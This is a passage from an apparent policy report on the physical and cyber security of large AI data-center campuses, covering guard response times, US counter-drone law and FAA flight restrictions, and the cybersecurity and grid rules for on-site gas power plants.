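Guards who arrive in time still have to stop the intruder. Aragon treats this as a separate step and calls it very difficult to measure, so designers rely on exercises and computer simulations. Two unarmed guards can probably handle a copper thief, but they can only watch several armed people from a distance and call the police.

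A deputy who starts 20 km away and averages 100 km/h needs 12 minutes to arrive, not counting the time to take the call. The intruder in the earlier example finished in seven and a half minutes. An operator who depends on that deputy has to delay an intruder for at least 12 minutes after the first alarm, and only strong walls and doors near the target can do that. The Abilene campus is inside the city limits, which should shorten the response, but a thinly populated county may have only a few deputies on duty.

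Local law enforcement agencies are still working out how these projects will affect them. *Cass County Sheriff talks security at A.I. data center discussions* (Coen, 2026) reports that the sheriff of Cass County, North Dakota, went to public meetings about data centers partly to learn how big a project would be. Growth can also pay for more officers. In Times Republican's *How can a data center help a police department?* (2026), the police chief of Altoona, Iowa, describes expanding his department as the town grew. But a large campus can have thousands of workers on site within a year of breaking ground, and a county may not collect the taxes or train the deputies that quickly.

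Much of the necessary preparation costs little. Police need a current map, a way through the gate, and someone to lead them to the right building among eight that look alike. The Counter Extremism Project notes that police, utilities, operators and contractors may each have only part of the information about a threat and recommends that they share it. It also warns that treating lawful opponents as extremists makes the few violent ones harder to find. An operator could also run an unannounced drill and time every step from the first alarm to the arrival of a patrol car. If police took 25 minutes to arrive and the doors could hold for only ten, the operator would need to speed up the response or strengthen the doors.

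### Whether strong buildings are enough

Given these numbers, an owner might give up on the outer fence and spend the whole security budget on the buildings. Walls are harder to get through than wire mesh, wind and deer don't set off indoor sensors, and the model weights are inside.

Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) separates defenses against forcible attack from defenses against espionage. Against force, it recommends detecting intruders as early as possible and delaying them long enough for guards to respond. Against espionage, which would include stealing model weights, it recommends placing barriers, access control and detection as close to the asset as possible, which also helps against insiders. A spy would probably rather enter with a badge than climb a fence, so adding more radar along the perimeter would do little to prevent the theft of weights.

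The argument fails for sabotage because chillers, transformers and turbines stand outdoors, where an intruder can disable them without entering a building. Detecting intruders only at the building wall also deprives guards of the minutes it takes to cross the site, and that extra time to respond is the main advantage of a large campus. Thousands of people also work outside the finished buildings, and they need protection from a violent intruder as much as the servers do.

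Guarding only the buildings would not shorten the perimeter by much. If Building 1 at Abilene were square and had one story, it would have about 850 meters of outside wall, and eight buildings like it would have 6.8 km. A fence around a square site of 875 acres would be 7.5 km long.

If the buildings and their outdoor equipment fit within 200 acres, a single square fence around them would be 3.6 km long, less than half the length of the fence at the property line. The operator could put the best sensors, the clear strip and most of the patrols at this inner fence. Radar could watch the land outside it, and an ordinary fence at the property line would keep people from wandering in by mistake. Each time the operator extends the inner fence around another live building, it should test the new sensors before switching off the old ones.

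## Drones over the campus and who may stop them

A small drone can fly over the fence and cross a square 1,000-acre campus in little more than two minutes. In the United States, the campus owner may detect a drone (find and track it) but generally may not mitigate it (jam, seize or destroy it). Since July 2026, some state and local police may do both, but few of them have the training to stop a drone.

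### What a drone can do

The simplest way to use a drone against a campus is to film it. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) cites a warning that drones are useful for scouting because they can fly past barriers and checkpoints. Satellites also photograph campuses, but a drone can return the same afternoon and film sideways through an open loading door.

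A drone can also carry a radio receiver to pick up the faint signals that working computers give off. On a large site, an eavesdropper outside the fence may be a kilometer from the nearest server. A drone 100 meters from the building is ten times closer, so in open air the signal reaching it is about 100 times stronger. None of the recorded flights described below is known to have involved such eavesdropping, and radio shielding in the walls would protect against it.

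Finally, a drone can drop something or crash. Criminals already fly drugs, weapons and phones into prisons. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2026) cites a 2021 Wired article about an attempt to disrupt the power grid with a drone. It also considers accidents, such as a pilot losing control and hitting equipment whose failure cuts the power. A campus's outdoor transformers and chillers are exposed to both attacks and accidents. In *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026), an FBI official said the bureau plans for explosive, chemical and biological payloads. He added that even a harmless object could start a stampede at a large event. A stampede could also happen on a building site with thousands of workers.

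### What people have recorded so far

The clearest case of drones damaging data centers is still the Iranian attack on Amazon's sites in the Gulf in March 2026. Iran used military drones, which local police with jammers would have little ability to stop. The American rules below deal mainly with smaller drones.

*How a drone investigation uncovered pollution violations* (Simon, 2026) describes how journalists at Floodlight used a drone to investigate DataOne's data center in Vineland, New Jersey. State regulators fined the company $1.07 million over gas-powered generators that had no permit. A guard would have had trouble telling the journalists' drone from a saboteur's, because a saboteur would also be interested in the power equipment.

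Nuclear plants give a rough idea of how often unexplained drones appear. Slashdot's *Dozens of Unexplained Drones Have Buzzed America's Nuclear Plants Since 2024* (2026) relays a report, based on official records, of dozens of drones over or near nuclear facilities between February 2024 and March 2026. One came within about 100 feet of a reactor. The FAA counts 54 commercial nuclear plant sites, which suggests very roughly one drone per site in two years. "Unexplained" means nobody identified the pilot, which is weak evidence of hostile intent.

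Drones are far more common around crowded places. By June 20, 2026, nine days after the soccer World Cup began, federal agencies had recorded more than 600 drones entering restricted airspace around its American venues, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026). Most of the pilots were probably careless fans. A famous or controversial campus can likewise expect far more harmless drones than dangerous ones.

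### Why an owner may not bring one down

A drone is legally an aircraft, and its control link is a radio communication, so most ways of stopping one could break a federal law that Congress wrote for other purposes.

| Federal law | What could break it |
|---|---|
| Aircraft sabotage law | Shooting a drone down or damaging it |
| Aircraft piracy law | Seizing control of it in flight |
| Communications Act, section 333 | Jamming its control link |
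| Satellite interference law | Jamming or faking the satellite signals it navigates by |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Hacking into its software |
| Wiretap Act and Pen/Trap Statute | Intercepting its signals, even just to locate it |

Section 333 forbids anyone to "willfully or maliciously interfere" with licensed or authorized radio communications, as quoted in *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026), a guide to the new rules by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. In 2018 Congress gave the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security relief from several of the other laws so that they could protect certain sites, but it did not give private owners comparable relief.

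Federal rules list cameras, infrared sensors, microphones and radar as ways to detect drones without special authority, according to Crenshaw and Roberti (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. These devices don't read the drone's transmissions, but many radio-based detectors do, and they can reveal its position, speed, battery level and flight mode. Capturing the content of those transmissions may violate the Wiretap Act, and recording only their addressing data may fall under the Pen/Trap Statute.

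Crenshaw and Roberti complain that the government's list leaves out radio detection. They want officials to state that the interception laws don't apply when an owner collects only flight data for security. The Chamber's members would benefit from that answer, but it is unclear whether the laws apply. The *Domestic Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems National Action Plan Legislative Proposal* (2022) would have let owners of critical infrastructure use detection equipment despite the interception and computer laws. That provision would have had little purpose if owners were already clearly free to do so.

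A simpler option is to receive Remote ID, a signal that most drones must broadcast. It identifies the drone, like a license plate, and helps authorities find the pilot's control station. Receiving a signal meant for people nearby should carry much less legal risk than decoding a private link. But a pilot planning a crime can switch Remote ID off or build a drone without it, so a receiver won't detect every drone.

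### New powers for trained police

In June 2025 President Trump ordered a federal effort against careless and unlawful drone flights. Congress then passed the SAFER SKIES Act, which he signed on December 18, 2025, as part of the annual defense bill. It lets federally trained state, local, tribal and territorial police detect drones and stop those that pose a credible threat, including to critical infrastructure.

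The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security set out the details in an interim rule that took effect on July 1, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes two levels of certification. An officer can qualify to detect drones through an online course and test. To jam, seize or destroy a drone, the officer must also train in person at the FBI's National Counter-UAS Training Center in Huntsville, Alabama, the only body that can certify anyone. The standard course takes two weeks. An officer with only the online certificate may not stop a drone even in an emergency.

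A police agency must notify the FBI at least 30 days before a mitigation operation and submit a signed plan at least seven days before it. Officers must tell air traffic control within five minutes of switching on a mitigation system, or as soon as practical after that. They must report any mitigation within 48 hours. Anyone who knowingly fails to give the required notices can be fined up to $100,000 per violation.

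The most useful provision for a campus is an exception for places that need continuing protection. According to the Congressional Research Service, a standing plan lasting up to 365 days can cover critical infrastructure sites, so a sheriff could prepare for a drone over the campus without knowing when it will come. The operator can't hire its own guards for this, because the rule keeps contractors from getting certificates. ASIS International reports that private security contractors may not operate mitigation systems or judge whether a drone is a threat.

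Police also needed permission to use the radio spectrum. The Federal Communications Commission announced that permission on July 2 in a fact sheet, *Supporting State, Local, and Tribal Efforts to Counter Drone Threats*. It also announced a ruling that trained police don't violate section 333 when they jam a drone under the new law. The permission lasts 180 days, so it will expire around December 29, 2026, unless the commission renews it.

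The ruling may not last either, because CTIA, the trade association of American wireless companies, has asked the commission to reconsider it. CTIA argues that the SAFER SKIES Act set aside other laws but not the Communications Act, and that a regulator can't grant an exemption Congress left out. The commission answers that police working under close federal supervision share the government's immunity. If CTIA wins, police could still use methods that don't interfere with radio, but they would lose one of the main ways to stop a drone without shooting at it.

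Training is the more immediate limit. By July 1, 2026, the FBI's school had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, after giving priority to World Cup cities. They could have staffed only about 14 posts nationwide around the clock. Crenshaw and Roberti call the single school a bottleneck and want the attorney general to open more sites, as the rule allows. In October, 29 governors asked for more places and for regional courses, according to *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement* (Walsh, 2026).

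The July count is five months old, and the school has presumably trained more people since. A report to Congress on how police are using the powers is due in December 2026 and should show whether training has caught up with demand. FCC (2026), the order that granted the spectrum permission, gives the powers' end date as December 31, 2031, well within the working life of a campus built today.

### What the FAA's flight restrictions would add

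In May 2026, the FAA proposed letting owners of important sites request an unmanned aircraft flight restriction (UAFR), which would close the airspace above a site to most drones. Congress had asked for such a process in 2016 and given the agency 180 days to create it. Comments on the proposal closed on July 6, and it was still a proposal in late October, according to Crenshaw and Roberti.

The proposed section 74.93 names data centers explicitly, so some of them would qualify. It sets no minimum for size or electrical power. A data center could apply if either of these is true:

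- It hosts data or platforms that several sectors depend on, and losing them could have a debilitating effect on national security, defense or critical government operations.
- It supports connected services whose disruption could debilitate several other sectors across a region or the country.

Internet exchange points, where networks connect to one another, qualify if they carry at least 1 terabit per second at peak, as do the data centers located with them. Exposed long-distance fiber cables at data centers also qualify if damage to them could seriously harm national security, defense or government operations.

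An AI campus doesn't fit these tests neatly. They measure how much other people depend on a site, so a campus could hold extremely valuable model weights and still fail them. Shutting down a campus that only trains models could cost its owner a fortune without interrupting any hospital or bank. A campus that runs models for thousands of businesses or for the armed forces has a much better case for meeting the tests.

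A campus may qualify more easily through its power equipment. The energy criteria cover power-generation facilities of at least 500 MW and substations of at least 345 kilovolts on the main Texas grid. The 900 MW plant planned for Microsoft's buildings in Abilene is big enough. The engines at the Shackelford County campus should be too, but the FAA could decide that a plant serving one private customer isn't critical infrastructure.

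Meeting the criteria would only start the process. The applicant would have to describe:

- drone traffic over the site during the previous 24 months, if it has the data
- what a drone could damage, and what would follow
- its existing perimeter and its plan for responding to drones
- the effect on neighbors and on other users of the airspace

The FAA would then publish each restriction it provisionally supported and take comments for at least 30 days. It could still refuse a site that met every criterion. A fast-built campus can't supply two years of records when its first building opens, but it could start keeping them when land clearing begins. The agency estimates that restrictions at more than 9,000 sites would cost $21 million to $31 million a year, including the government's reviews, or at most about $3,400 per site.

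A restriction would last up to five years, and the owner could then ask for another term. It would normally stop at the property line and at 400 feet above the ground. Licensed commercial pilots could still fly through if they broadcast Remote ID, notified the site and crossed in the shortest practicable time, but hobbyists would have to go around. A stricter version for the most sensitive sites would require permission for every flight, and a private site would generally need a federal security agency or the military to support its application.

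Neither version would authorize the owner to interfere with a drone. In *Restricting Drones Near Critical Infrastructure Sites*, the FAA expects the site operator to call the police, and the pilot could then face fines, loss of a license or criminal charges. Law-abiding pilots would stay away or announce themselves, so guards would have fewer drones to worry about. But a spy could ignore the restriction or hover just outside the property line, where it wouldn't apply.

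### Letting owners act for themselves

Two bills in Congress would go further. The *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act* (Cotton), a Senate bill, would let owners of covered facilities use their own staff or contractors to stop drones that pose a credible threat. A House bill of the same name (Van Epps, 2026) has nearly identical text. Guards would need federal training and approved equipment. The bills would also authorize $250 million in grants and protect owners from lawsuits unless they were grossly negligent or deliberately broke the rules.

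Neither bill mentions data centers. The secretary of homeland security would choose the covered facilities, which must include, "at a minimum," nuclear plants and the grid's key substations, transformer stations and control centers. The secretary could add an AI campus, but its owner couldn't count on that. A large substation on the campus might qualify even if the data halls beside it did not. Guards could then act against a drone that threatened the transformers, but would need another legal basis to act against one that was only filming the loading dock for servers.

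The bills also have the gap that CTIA found in the police law. They list the aircraft, computer, satellite and interception laws that owners could disregard, but not section 333 of the Communications Act. A clause that treats the owner's actions as federal for liability purposes may be enough to cover jamming, but Congress could settle the question by adding section 333 to the list.

France's parliament passed a law in August 2026 that lets approved operators of critical infrastructure and their contractors detect, jam and shoot down drones near designated facilities, according to Defense News' *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones* (2026). The law followed a series of drone flights over critical and military sites, including a nuclear submarine base. Some European utilities want permission to shoot drones down themselves, and the head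 of the industry body Eurelectric warned that covert attacks could cause heating outages that winter.

Rules elsewhere in Europe vary widely, and companies worry about who may order a response and who pays if a falling drone hurts someone. The case for private action is also stronger in Europe than in America, because European governments are responding to a wave of drone incursions since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. France's experience will show whether company guards can use these powers safely. American lawmakers could learn from its first year of records, especially the number of lawful drones that guards bring down by mistake.

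### One drone, from sighting to report

Suppose a drone approaches a square 1,000-acre campus in Texas. The campus has radar but no flight restriction, and the local sheriff has a trained officer, approved equipment and a standing plan for the site.

1. Radar shows a small object 1 km outside the fence, heading for the central building at 15 meters per second. It will cross the fence in 67 seconds and reach the building 67 seconds after that.
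2. An operator points a camera at it, looks for a Remote ID signal and checks the day's list of approved flights. Builders may be using drones to survey their own work.
3. The drone isn't on the list. The operator calls the sheriff, and supervisors stop crane lifts and move people out from under its path. Guards may film the drone. They may not jam it, net it or ram it with another one.
4. If Remote ID shows where the pilot is standing, deputies go there first. The pilot may be a licensed photographer who has broken no law.
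5. If the drone seems to carry something dangerous, the trained officer decides whether the threat is credible and what response would be proportionate. If the officer switches on a jammer, air traffic control must hear about it within five minutes and again when the action ends.
6. Guards keep people away from anything that fell and leave it to bomb technicians. They also search the roofs and yards for objects nobody saw drop.
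7. The sheriff's office files its report within 48 hours. The campus saves its radar and camera records, which would also support a later application for a flight restriction.

The drone reached the building in a little over two minutes, long before a deputy 20 km away could arrive. The deputy can intercept it only if he and his equipment are already on the campus. A sheriff might arrange that for a specific threat, but surely not every day.

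For the rest of the year, an owner has to rely on measures that need no permission, such as putting roofs or screens over exposed equipment, unloading servers indoors, and storing spare parts far from the equipment they would replace. Before closing any airspace, the FAA would expect an applicant to have taken reasonable steps like these. Unlike jammers, these measures also work when nobody notices the drone.

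### Objections to stopping drones

Jamming can endanger aircraft because, as Vincent notes, it may disrupt the radar, communications and satellite navigation of passing airliners. In November 2026 five federal departments signed an agreement under which the FAA will quickly review the safety of proposed counter-drone systems and can restrict airspace if it thinks a system needs more safeguards. The departments didn't publish the text, so outsiders can't tell who decides when the FAA and the military disagree. The five-minute notice also allows police to warn air traffic control after jamming has started. That is reasonable if a drone is carrying a bomb, but it is a poor routine practice for a campus near an airport.

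On a campus under construction, a badly aimed jammer could cut off phones and handheld radios just as supervisors were trying to move thousands of people. CTIA wants a closely monitored trial before police jam drones across the country, and wants police to notify or coordinate with affected wireless companies first. Supporters reply that federal agencies test each product before adding it to the approved list. But if the list has no products yet for a type of equipment, police may use any product of that type once they have the mitigation certificate and the manufacturer's training. CTIA's trial would be well worth a few months' delay, at least for jammers.

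Press freedom is harder to protect. Floodlight's investigation shows why the public may want drones near a data center, and a company could easily describe a drone filming something embarrassing as a threat. The interim rule forbids police to use their powers "solely" to monitor or disrupt people exercising First Amendment rights, so an officer who gives any second reason might avoid the ban. Police must also delete intercepted communications within 180 days, with some exceptions, and keep records for at least six years in a form auditors can search. These safeguards help after the event, but they don't recover the footage a journalist loses when a drone is destroyed.

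The FAA's proposal could make it harder for journalists to document violations at these sites. A journalist with a commercial drone license could enter a standard restricted zone, but would first have to give the site a name, a phone number, and the time and area of the flight, then cross as quickly as practicable. The advance notice would give the company time to switch off an unpermitted generator, and the quick crossing would leave little time to film. The FAA could fix this by letting accredited or licensed photographers notify the agency instead of the site and stay for a limited period. Either way, journalists could still film from outside the property line.

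Drone companies also have an interest in open airspace. The FAA gives the example of a hospital whose drones carry blood or organs over a site because that is the shortest route. It would require applicants to describe how a restriction would affect such flights and what they have done to reduce those effects. It also turned down a railroad industry request to allow restrictions over about 140,000 miles of track. A campus owner could avoid much of this conflict by requesting a restriction over only the substations, turbines and chillers, the equipment that a small drone is most likely to damage. Most of a 1,000-acre site is roads, storage yards and open land, which could stay open to drones.

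## Cybersecurity of on-site power plants

A campus that generates its own electricity has to protect the controls of its turbines, batteries and breakers from false commands, which physical barriers such as drone screens can't stop. The owner of an ordinary data center mostly leaves this job to the utility. In return, the campus depends less on power lines and substations that its guards can't watch.

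### Why campuses make their own power

AI campuses build power plants on site mainly to get power sooner. Epoch AI found that at least three of the seven American Stargate sites will burn gas on site to avoid long queues for a grid connection, which probably saves time but raises costs. A fourth, in Milam County, Texas, will get most of its power from generation and storage that a SoftBank subsidiary plans to build. A campus on grid power can also have large electrical controls. The Stargate project in Michigan, for example, is paying for a battery system to support its supply from the local utility.

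Equipment shortages also affect how these plants are built. A developer who can't get gas turbines in time may start with small generators and add other power sources later, according to Simonovich and Beato in *Why data centres are reshaping resilience and cybersecurity for critical infrastructure*. (Simonovich works for Siemens Energy, which makes turbines.) Each addition brings new controllers, which someone has to connect while servers are running.

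More campuses may build their own power plants. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the interstate grid and the country's reliability standards. Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, reports that the proposals grid operators filed with FERC in November included rules for customers that bring their own generating capacity.

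### From the turbine to the server

Electricity passes through several pieces of equipment on its way to a server, and each has its own control system.

| Equipment | Control system | What it does | What a wrong command or setting could cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbine | Turbine controller | Sets fuel, speed and temperature | A shutdown, or damage over time |
| Battery | Inverter | Turns the battery's direct current into alternating current and sets how fast it charges or discharges | Loss of backup, unstable voltage |
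| Transformers and cables | Protective relay | Opens a breaker when current or voltage leaves a safe range | Healthy equipment disconnects, or faulty equipment stays on |
| The whole plant | Site power controller | Divides the load among turbines, batteries and the grid | Several supplies fail together |
| Cooling | Building management system | Runs chillers, pumps and fans | Servers overheat with the power still on |
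| Server racks | Uninterruptible power supply (UPS) | Bridges short interruptions with its own batteries | Servers stop, or leave the grid needlessly |

The site power controller needs the strongest protection because it can affect everything else, whereas a fault in one turbine's controller normally disables only that turbine. Owners can also limit the damage from any bad command by fitting safety devices that work independently of the control computer, such as a mechanism that shuts off a turbine's fuel when the turbine spins too fast.

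Building management is often the weakest of these systems. In CyberScoop's *Why data centers now belong on the critical infrastructure list*, a Claroty executive writes that such systems stay in service for many years, have inconsistent safeguards and are frequently exposed to the internet. Claroty has a commercial interest because it sells security for industrial equipment, but the claim about age is plausible because owners replace chillers far less often than servers.

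### Vendors and maintenance staff

Makers of turbines and batteries often monitor their machines remotely, because a specialist who watches hundreds of them may notice a failing part before the on-site crew does. Attackers can also exploit this connection. According to CyberScoop, they like such trusted routes because the routes can be easier to compromise than a well-defended perimeter. If a manufacturer can send commands to machines at 50 plants, someone who steals its passwords has a way into all 50.

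An operator can keep most of the benefit of remote access by letting the equipment manufacturer see readings but not change settings. When an engineer needs control, on-site staff can give a named person access for a fixed time, record the session and disconnect it if something looks wrong. Simonovich and Beato also recommend closing unused network ports and reviewing the protections regularly, since they tend to weaken over time.

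Visiting technicians can also spread malicious software between sites. A contractor may use the same laptop to service a utility's turbine on Monday and the campus's on Tuesday. The simplest defense is a maintenance laptop that never leaves the campus. The operator should also give technicians who look after both power and cooling a separate account for each, so that one stolen password doesn't open both systems.

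### Why the link to the servers matters

Operators have good reasons to connect the power controls to the server network. If a turbine stops, software can slow the servers within seconds, and the remaining turbines may be able to carry the reduced load. But the connection can also give an attacker who has broken into either system a route to the other.

An intruder may be able to halt operations without reaching the industrial controls. In March 2026, attackers reportedly wiped thousands of servers and other devices at the medical device maker Stryker, and production stopped worldwide, according to CyberScoop.

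A one-way data link from the power plant to the servers removes much of the risk. It carries readings that the servers can use to slow themselves down, but sends nothing back to the plant. However, the servers and turbines also share power cables. The American Security Project warns that attackers who control how a data center schedules its work could make its demand jump or fall by more than 100 MW. A firewall can't filter this out because it is a real change in the load on the turbines. Batteries and fixed limits on how fast the servers may change their power use offer better protection.

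### Which grid security rules apply

The American grid's mandatory cybersecurity rules are NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which FERC approves. Because they exist to protect the grid, they apply to a plant according to the harm it could do to the grid, regardless of how valuable the plant's customer is.

NERC's rules do not cover a plant with no connection to the grid. For connected plants, the threshold is set by NERC's definition of the "bulk electric system", which normally includes a generator rated above 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA), or a plant above 75 MVA in total, if it connects at 100 kilovolts (kV) or more. One MVA is roughly 1 MW for this purpose.

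The definition excludes a behind-the-meter plant if it provides no more than 75 MVA of net capacity to the grid and the campus has a qualifying arrangement for backup power. A large plant can therefore avoid the CIP rules if its owner uses nearly all the power on site.

The standard CIP-002 sorts control systems at covered plants by their possible effect on the grid. A plant's systems are medium impact if they could, within 15 minutes, disrupt units that together produce at least 1,500 MW. A smaller plant is also medium impact if grid planners designate it as essential. Nearly all other covered plants are low impact. Their owners need basic controls on physical and electronic access, a plan for responding to incidents, and checks on portable devices and vendors' connections. Medium-impact plants must also meet detailed rules on network boundaries, software updates and recovery, and the CIP-004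 personnel rules.

FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) approved stricter rules for low-impact systems because a coordinated attack on many small systems could do as much harm as an attack on a large one. Owners will have to authenticate remote users, protect passwords in transit and detect malicious traffic. The order took effect on May 26, 2026, but that is not the compliance deadline.

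Two members of the public objected that a company could detect an intruder and still respond too slowly. FERC declined to add a response requirement, pointing out that owners must already have incident plans, but it encouraged NERC to recommend response times. On the same day, FERC approved 11 updated CIP standards that let grid companies use virtualization, which means running several virtual computers on one physical machine.

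### New rules for data centers on the grid

Until recently, NERC regulated companies that produce or carry electricity but not the data centers that consume it. It set up a task force on large loads in August 2024 and issued a first set of recommendations in September 2025, according to its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026). A NERC working group then concluded in *Assessment of Gaps in Existing Practices, Requirements, and Reliability Standards* (2026) that the existing standards were inadequate for large loads, including on security.

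NERC followed in May 2026 with an alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). It advised utilities and grid operators to collect each data center's relay and UPS settings, details of its on-site generation and how fast its demand can change. The alert isn't binding, but recipients had to report what they had done. A voluntary guideline from the same month, NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), has a chapter on physical and cyber security.

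Mandatory rules are close. In July, FERC ordered NERC to file the first standards for data centers by December 31, and a plan for further ones by March 1, 2027 (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). In August, NERC (2026) proposed two new types of regulated company, the Computational Load Owner and the Computational Load Operator. The standards passed an industry ballot by mid-October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*), and NERC submitted its proposed requirements to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

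*NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026), a presentation by an engineer at the Texas grid operator ERCOT, summarizes the August drafts of three new standards. The standards would apply to data centers of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kV or more, whereas an earlier draft set the thresholds at 20 MW and 60 kV. Owners would have to share technical data, follow the grid operator's instructions and record when their breakers open, including the breakers for on-site generation. These records would help investigators tell an equipment fault from an attack, but none of the three is a cybersecurity standard. NERC's large-load group has passed cybersecurity to NERC's Security Working Group. For now, a campus could become a regulated part of the grid while its own power plant stays outside the CIP cybersecurity rules.

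### One plant, with and without the grid

Suppose a campus needs 360 MW and has twelve 40 MW gas turbines, or 480 MW in total. Nine turbines can power the whole campus, which leaves up to 120 MW to sell. If there is a grid connection, it runs at 138 kV, and the backup arrangement meets the terms of the exclusion.

| How the owner uses the plant | CIP rules for the plant | NERC's proposed data center standards |
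|---|---|---|
| No grid connection | None | None |
| Connected, provides up to 60 MW to the grid | Usually none, because of the exclusion | Apply to the campus |
| Connected, provides up to 120 MW to the grid | Low impact | Apply to the campus |

Every row has the same turbines and controllers. The plant would have to be more than three times as large to qualify as medium impact under the CIP rules on size alone. The engines planned for Shackelford County should exceed that size, since the campus will draw about 2 GW, but the rules won't apply to them if the site never connects to the grid.

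The exclusion in the middle row relies on a control system that it leaves outside the CIP rules. If the servers suddenly stopped while the turbines were producing 420 MW, all of that power could flow onto the grid until the controls cut the fuel or opened a breaker. In its May alert, NERC advised utilities to test the automatic schemes that keep behind-the-meter plants from exporting power without permission.

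A plant without a grid connection has a different problem. American power systems run at 60 hertz (Hz), meaning that the current completes 60 cycles a second. When demand suddenly drops, the turbines speed up and the frequency rises. At first it rises by

(60 ÷ 2) × (P ÷ E) Hz per second,

where P is the surplus power in megawatts and E is the energy stored in the spinning machines in megawatt-seconds. Suppose ten turbines are running and together store 1,200 megawatt-seconds. If the servers drop 100 MW, the frequency rises by 2.5 Hz per second. It would pass 62 Hz in less than a second if nothing responded, and relays might start disconnecting turbines to protect them. On a grid the size of Texas's, with perhaps 200,000 megawatt-seconds, the same drop would raise the frequency by only 0.015 Hz per second.

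Batteries can absorb the surplus in a fraction of a second, so a plant of this kind can work well. But the battery's inverter is then essential to normal operation, so the owner should protect it as carefully as the turbines.

The low-impact rules for plants that serve the public seem a reasonable minimum for any on-site plant connected to the grid, however little it exports, because a sudden failure would affect the neighbors. These rules are fairly short, so compliance shouldn't delay a project much. If a plant has no grid connection, a failure would mainly harm the campus and its customers, and a company such as OpenAI could require the same controls by contract.

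### What attackers have done to control systems

None of the attacks below is publicly known to have hit a campus power plant. Russia used cyberattacks to disrupt electricity in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, but the recent American cases mostly involve water systems and utilities.

In November 2023, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard broke into industrial controllers at the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The attackers defaced the operators' screen, and staff had to run the system by hand, according to the American Security Project. Iran-linked attacks on similar controllers continued until April 2026, when NERC confirmed that it was monitoring the grid for more. This monitoring is not evidence that an attack reached a power plant. To keep operating after an attack like the one in Aliquippa, a site needs people who can run its equipment without the usual screens, which is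 much harder with twelve turbines and thousands of server racks than with a small water system.

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, enters networks and waits, apparently so that China could disrupt them during a conflict over Taiwan. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported that the hackers had kept access to some communications, energy, transport and water networks for at least five years. The American Security Project puts the number of victims at about 200, including 13 gas pipeline operators. The pipeline figure may come from a different Chinese campaign, since CISA and the FBI earlier reported 13 confirmed pipeline break-ins from 2011 to 2013. Either way, a campus that runs on gas depends on an industry whose networks Chinese hackers have entered before.

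In a single campaign in October 2026, attackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature, which forced the stores to throw away food, according to WilmerHale. This is the closest precedent for an attack on a campus's cooling. A company that uses the same chiller controls in eight buildings could lose cooling in all eight the same way.

On December 5, 2026, the FBI warned that campaigns using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported. The warning is a good reason to check a site's defenses, but because it covers whole sectors, it doesn't show how often attackers target plants like the one at Abilene.

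### Data centers that leave the grid without warning

The largest power incidents at data centers so far have not involved hackers. At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, a mechanical failure took a 230 kV line out of service in Northern Virginia. The grid's protection worked as intended, but data centers drawing about 3,800 MW switched to backup power, according to PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States. That was nearly 4% of PJM's load at the time.

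A short circuit makes the voltage dip briefly across the surrounding area. Many data centers are set to disconnect from the grid when they sense such a dip, to protect their servers. In Virginia, a first group drawing 2,970 MW disconnected, and the loss of demand pushed the voltage up. The high voltage then caused a second group drawing 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM reduced generation and brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, well under the 30 that NERC allows.

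*July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a presentation by a PJM manager, attributed the loss to the data centers' "ride-through", their ability to stay connected through a short disturbance. Two earlier events in the same area, in July 2024 and February 2025, involved about 1,500 MW each. According to *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a POWER Magazine commentary by a designer of data center power systems, NERC investigated the 2024 event and found that the customers' own protection had disconnected all of the load.

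*ERCOT Large Electronic Load Ride-Through Requirements (Proposed)* (Gravois, 2026) lists similar events in Texas since 2023. At least three involved a single industrial site rather than data centers. Texas has since adopted a rule on how large computing loads must ride through voltage and frequency changes, and a NERC working group has suggested it as a national model, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Risk*. National ride-through requirements must wait until 2027 because NERC left them out of its first standards.

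Although these incidents involved backup power rather than a campus plant that supplies electricity every day, they show how much load ordinary settings can disconnect at once. Someone who secretly changed the same setting at many sites might cause a similar loss on purpose. Better ride-through would reduce the effect of accidents, but operators would also need to check regularly that relay and UPS settings still match the approved ones.

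### Foreign-made equipment

Equipment could also arrive with a hidden weakness. According to the American Security Project, power distribution units, cooling controllers and building management systems come from a small set of vendors with opaque supply chains. It names Chinese suppliers of circuit boards, optical parts and liquid cooling, but no Chinese supplier of power plant controls. WilmerHale gives no example of tampered power equipment.

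The most specific public allegation came in May 2025, when Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made solar inverters and batteries. Such a device could let an outsider bypass the owner's firewall. Reuters didn't establish who had installed the devices or why, and a manufacturer might add a radio to make servicing easier.

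A country-of-origin label is a poor guide to this risk. An inverter assembled in Texas can run software written in China, while a Chinese-made steel tank has no software. WilmerHale recommends finding out where a supplier designs, builds, programs, updates and services each important system, and who ultimately owns the supplier. Owners should focus on parts that can receive commands or updates. If they can't replace a part in time, they can block its outside connections, test updates before installing them by hand, and search a sample of units for unexpected radios.

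### When on-site power makes a campus more resilient

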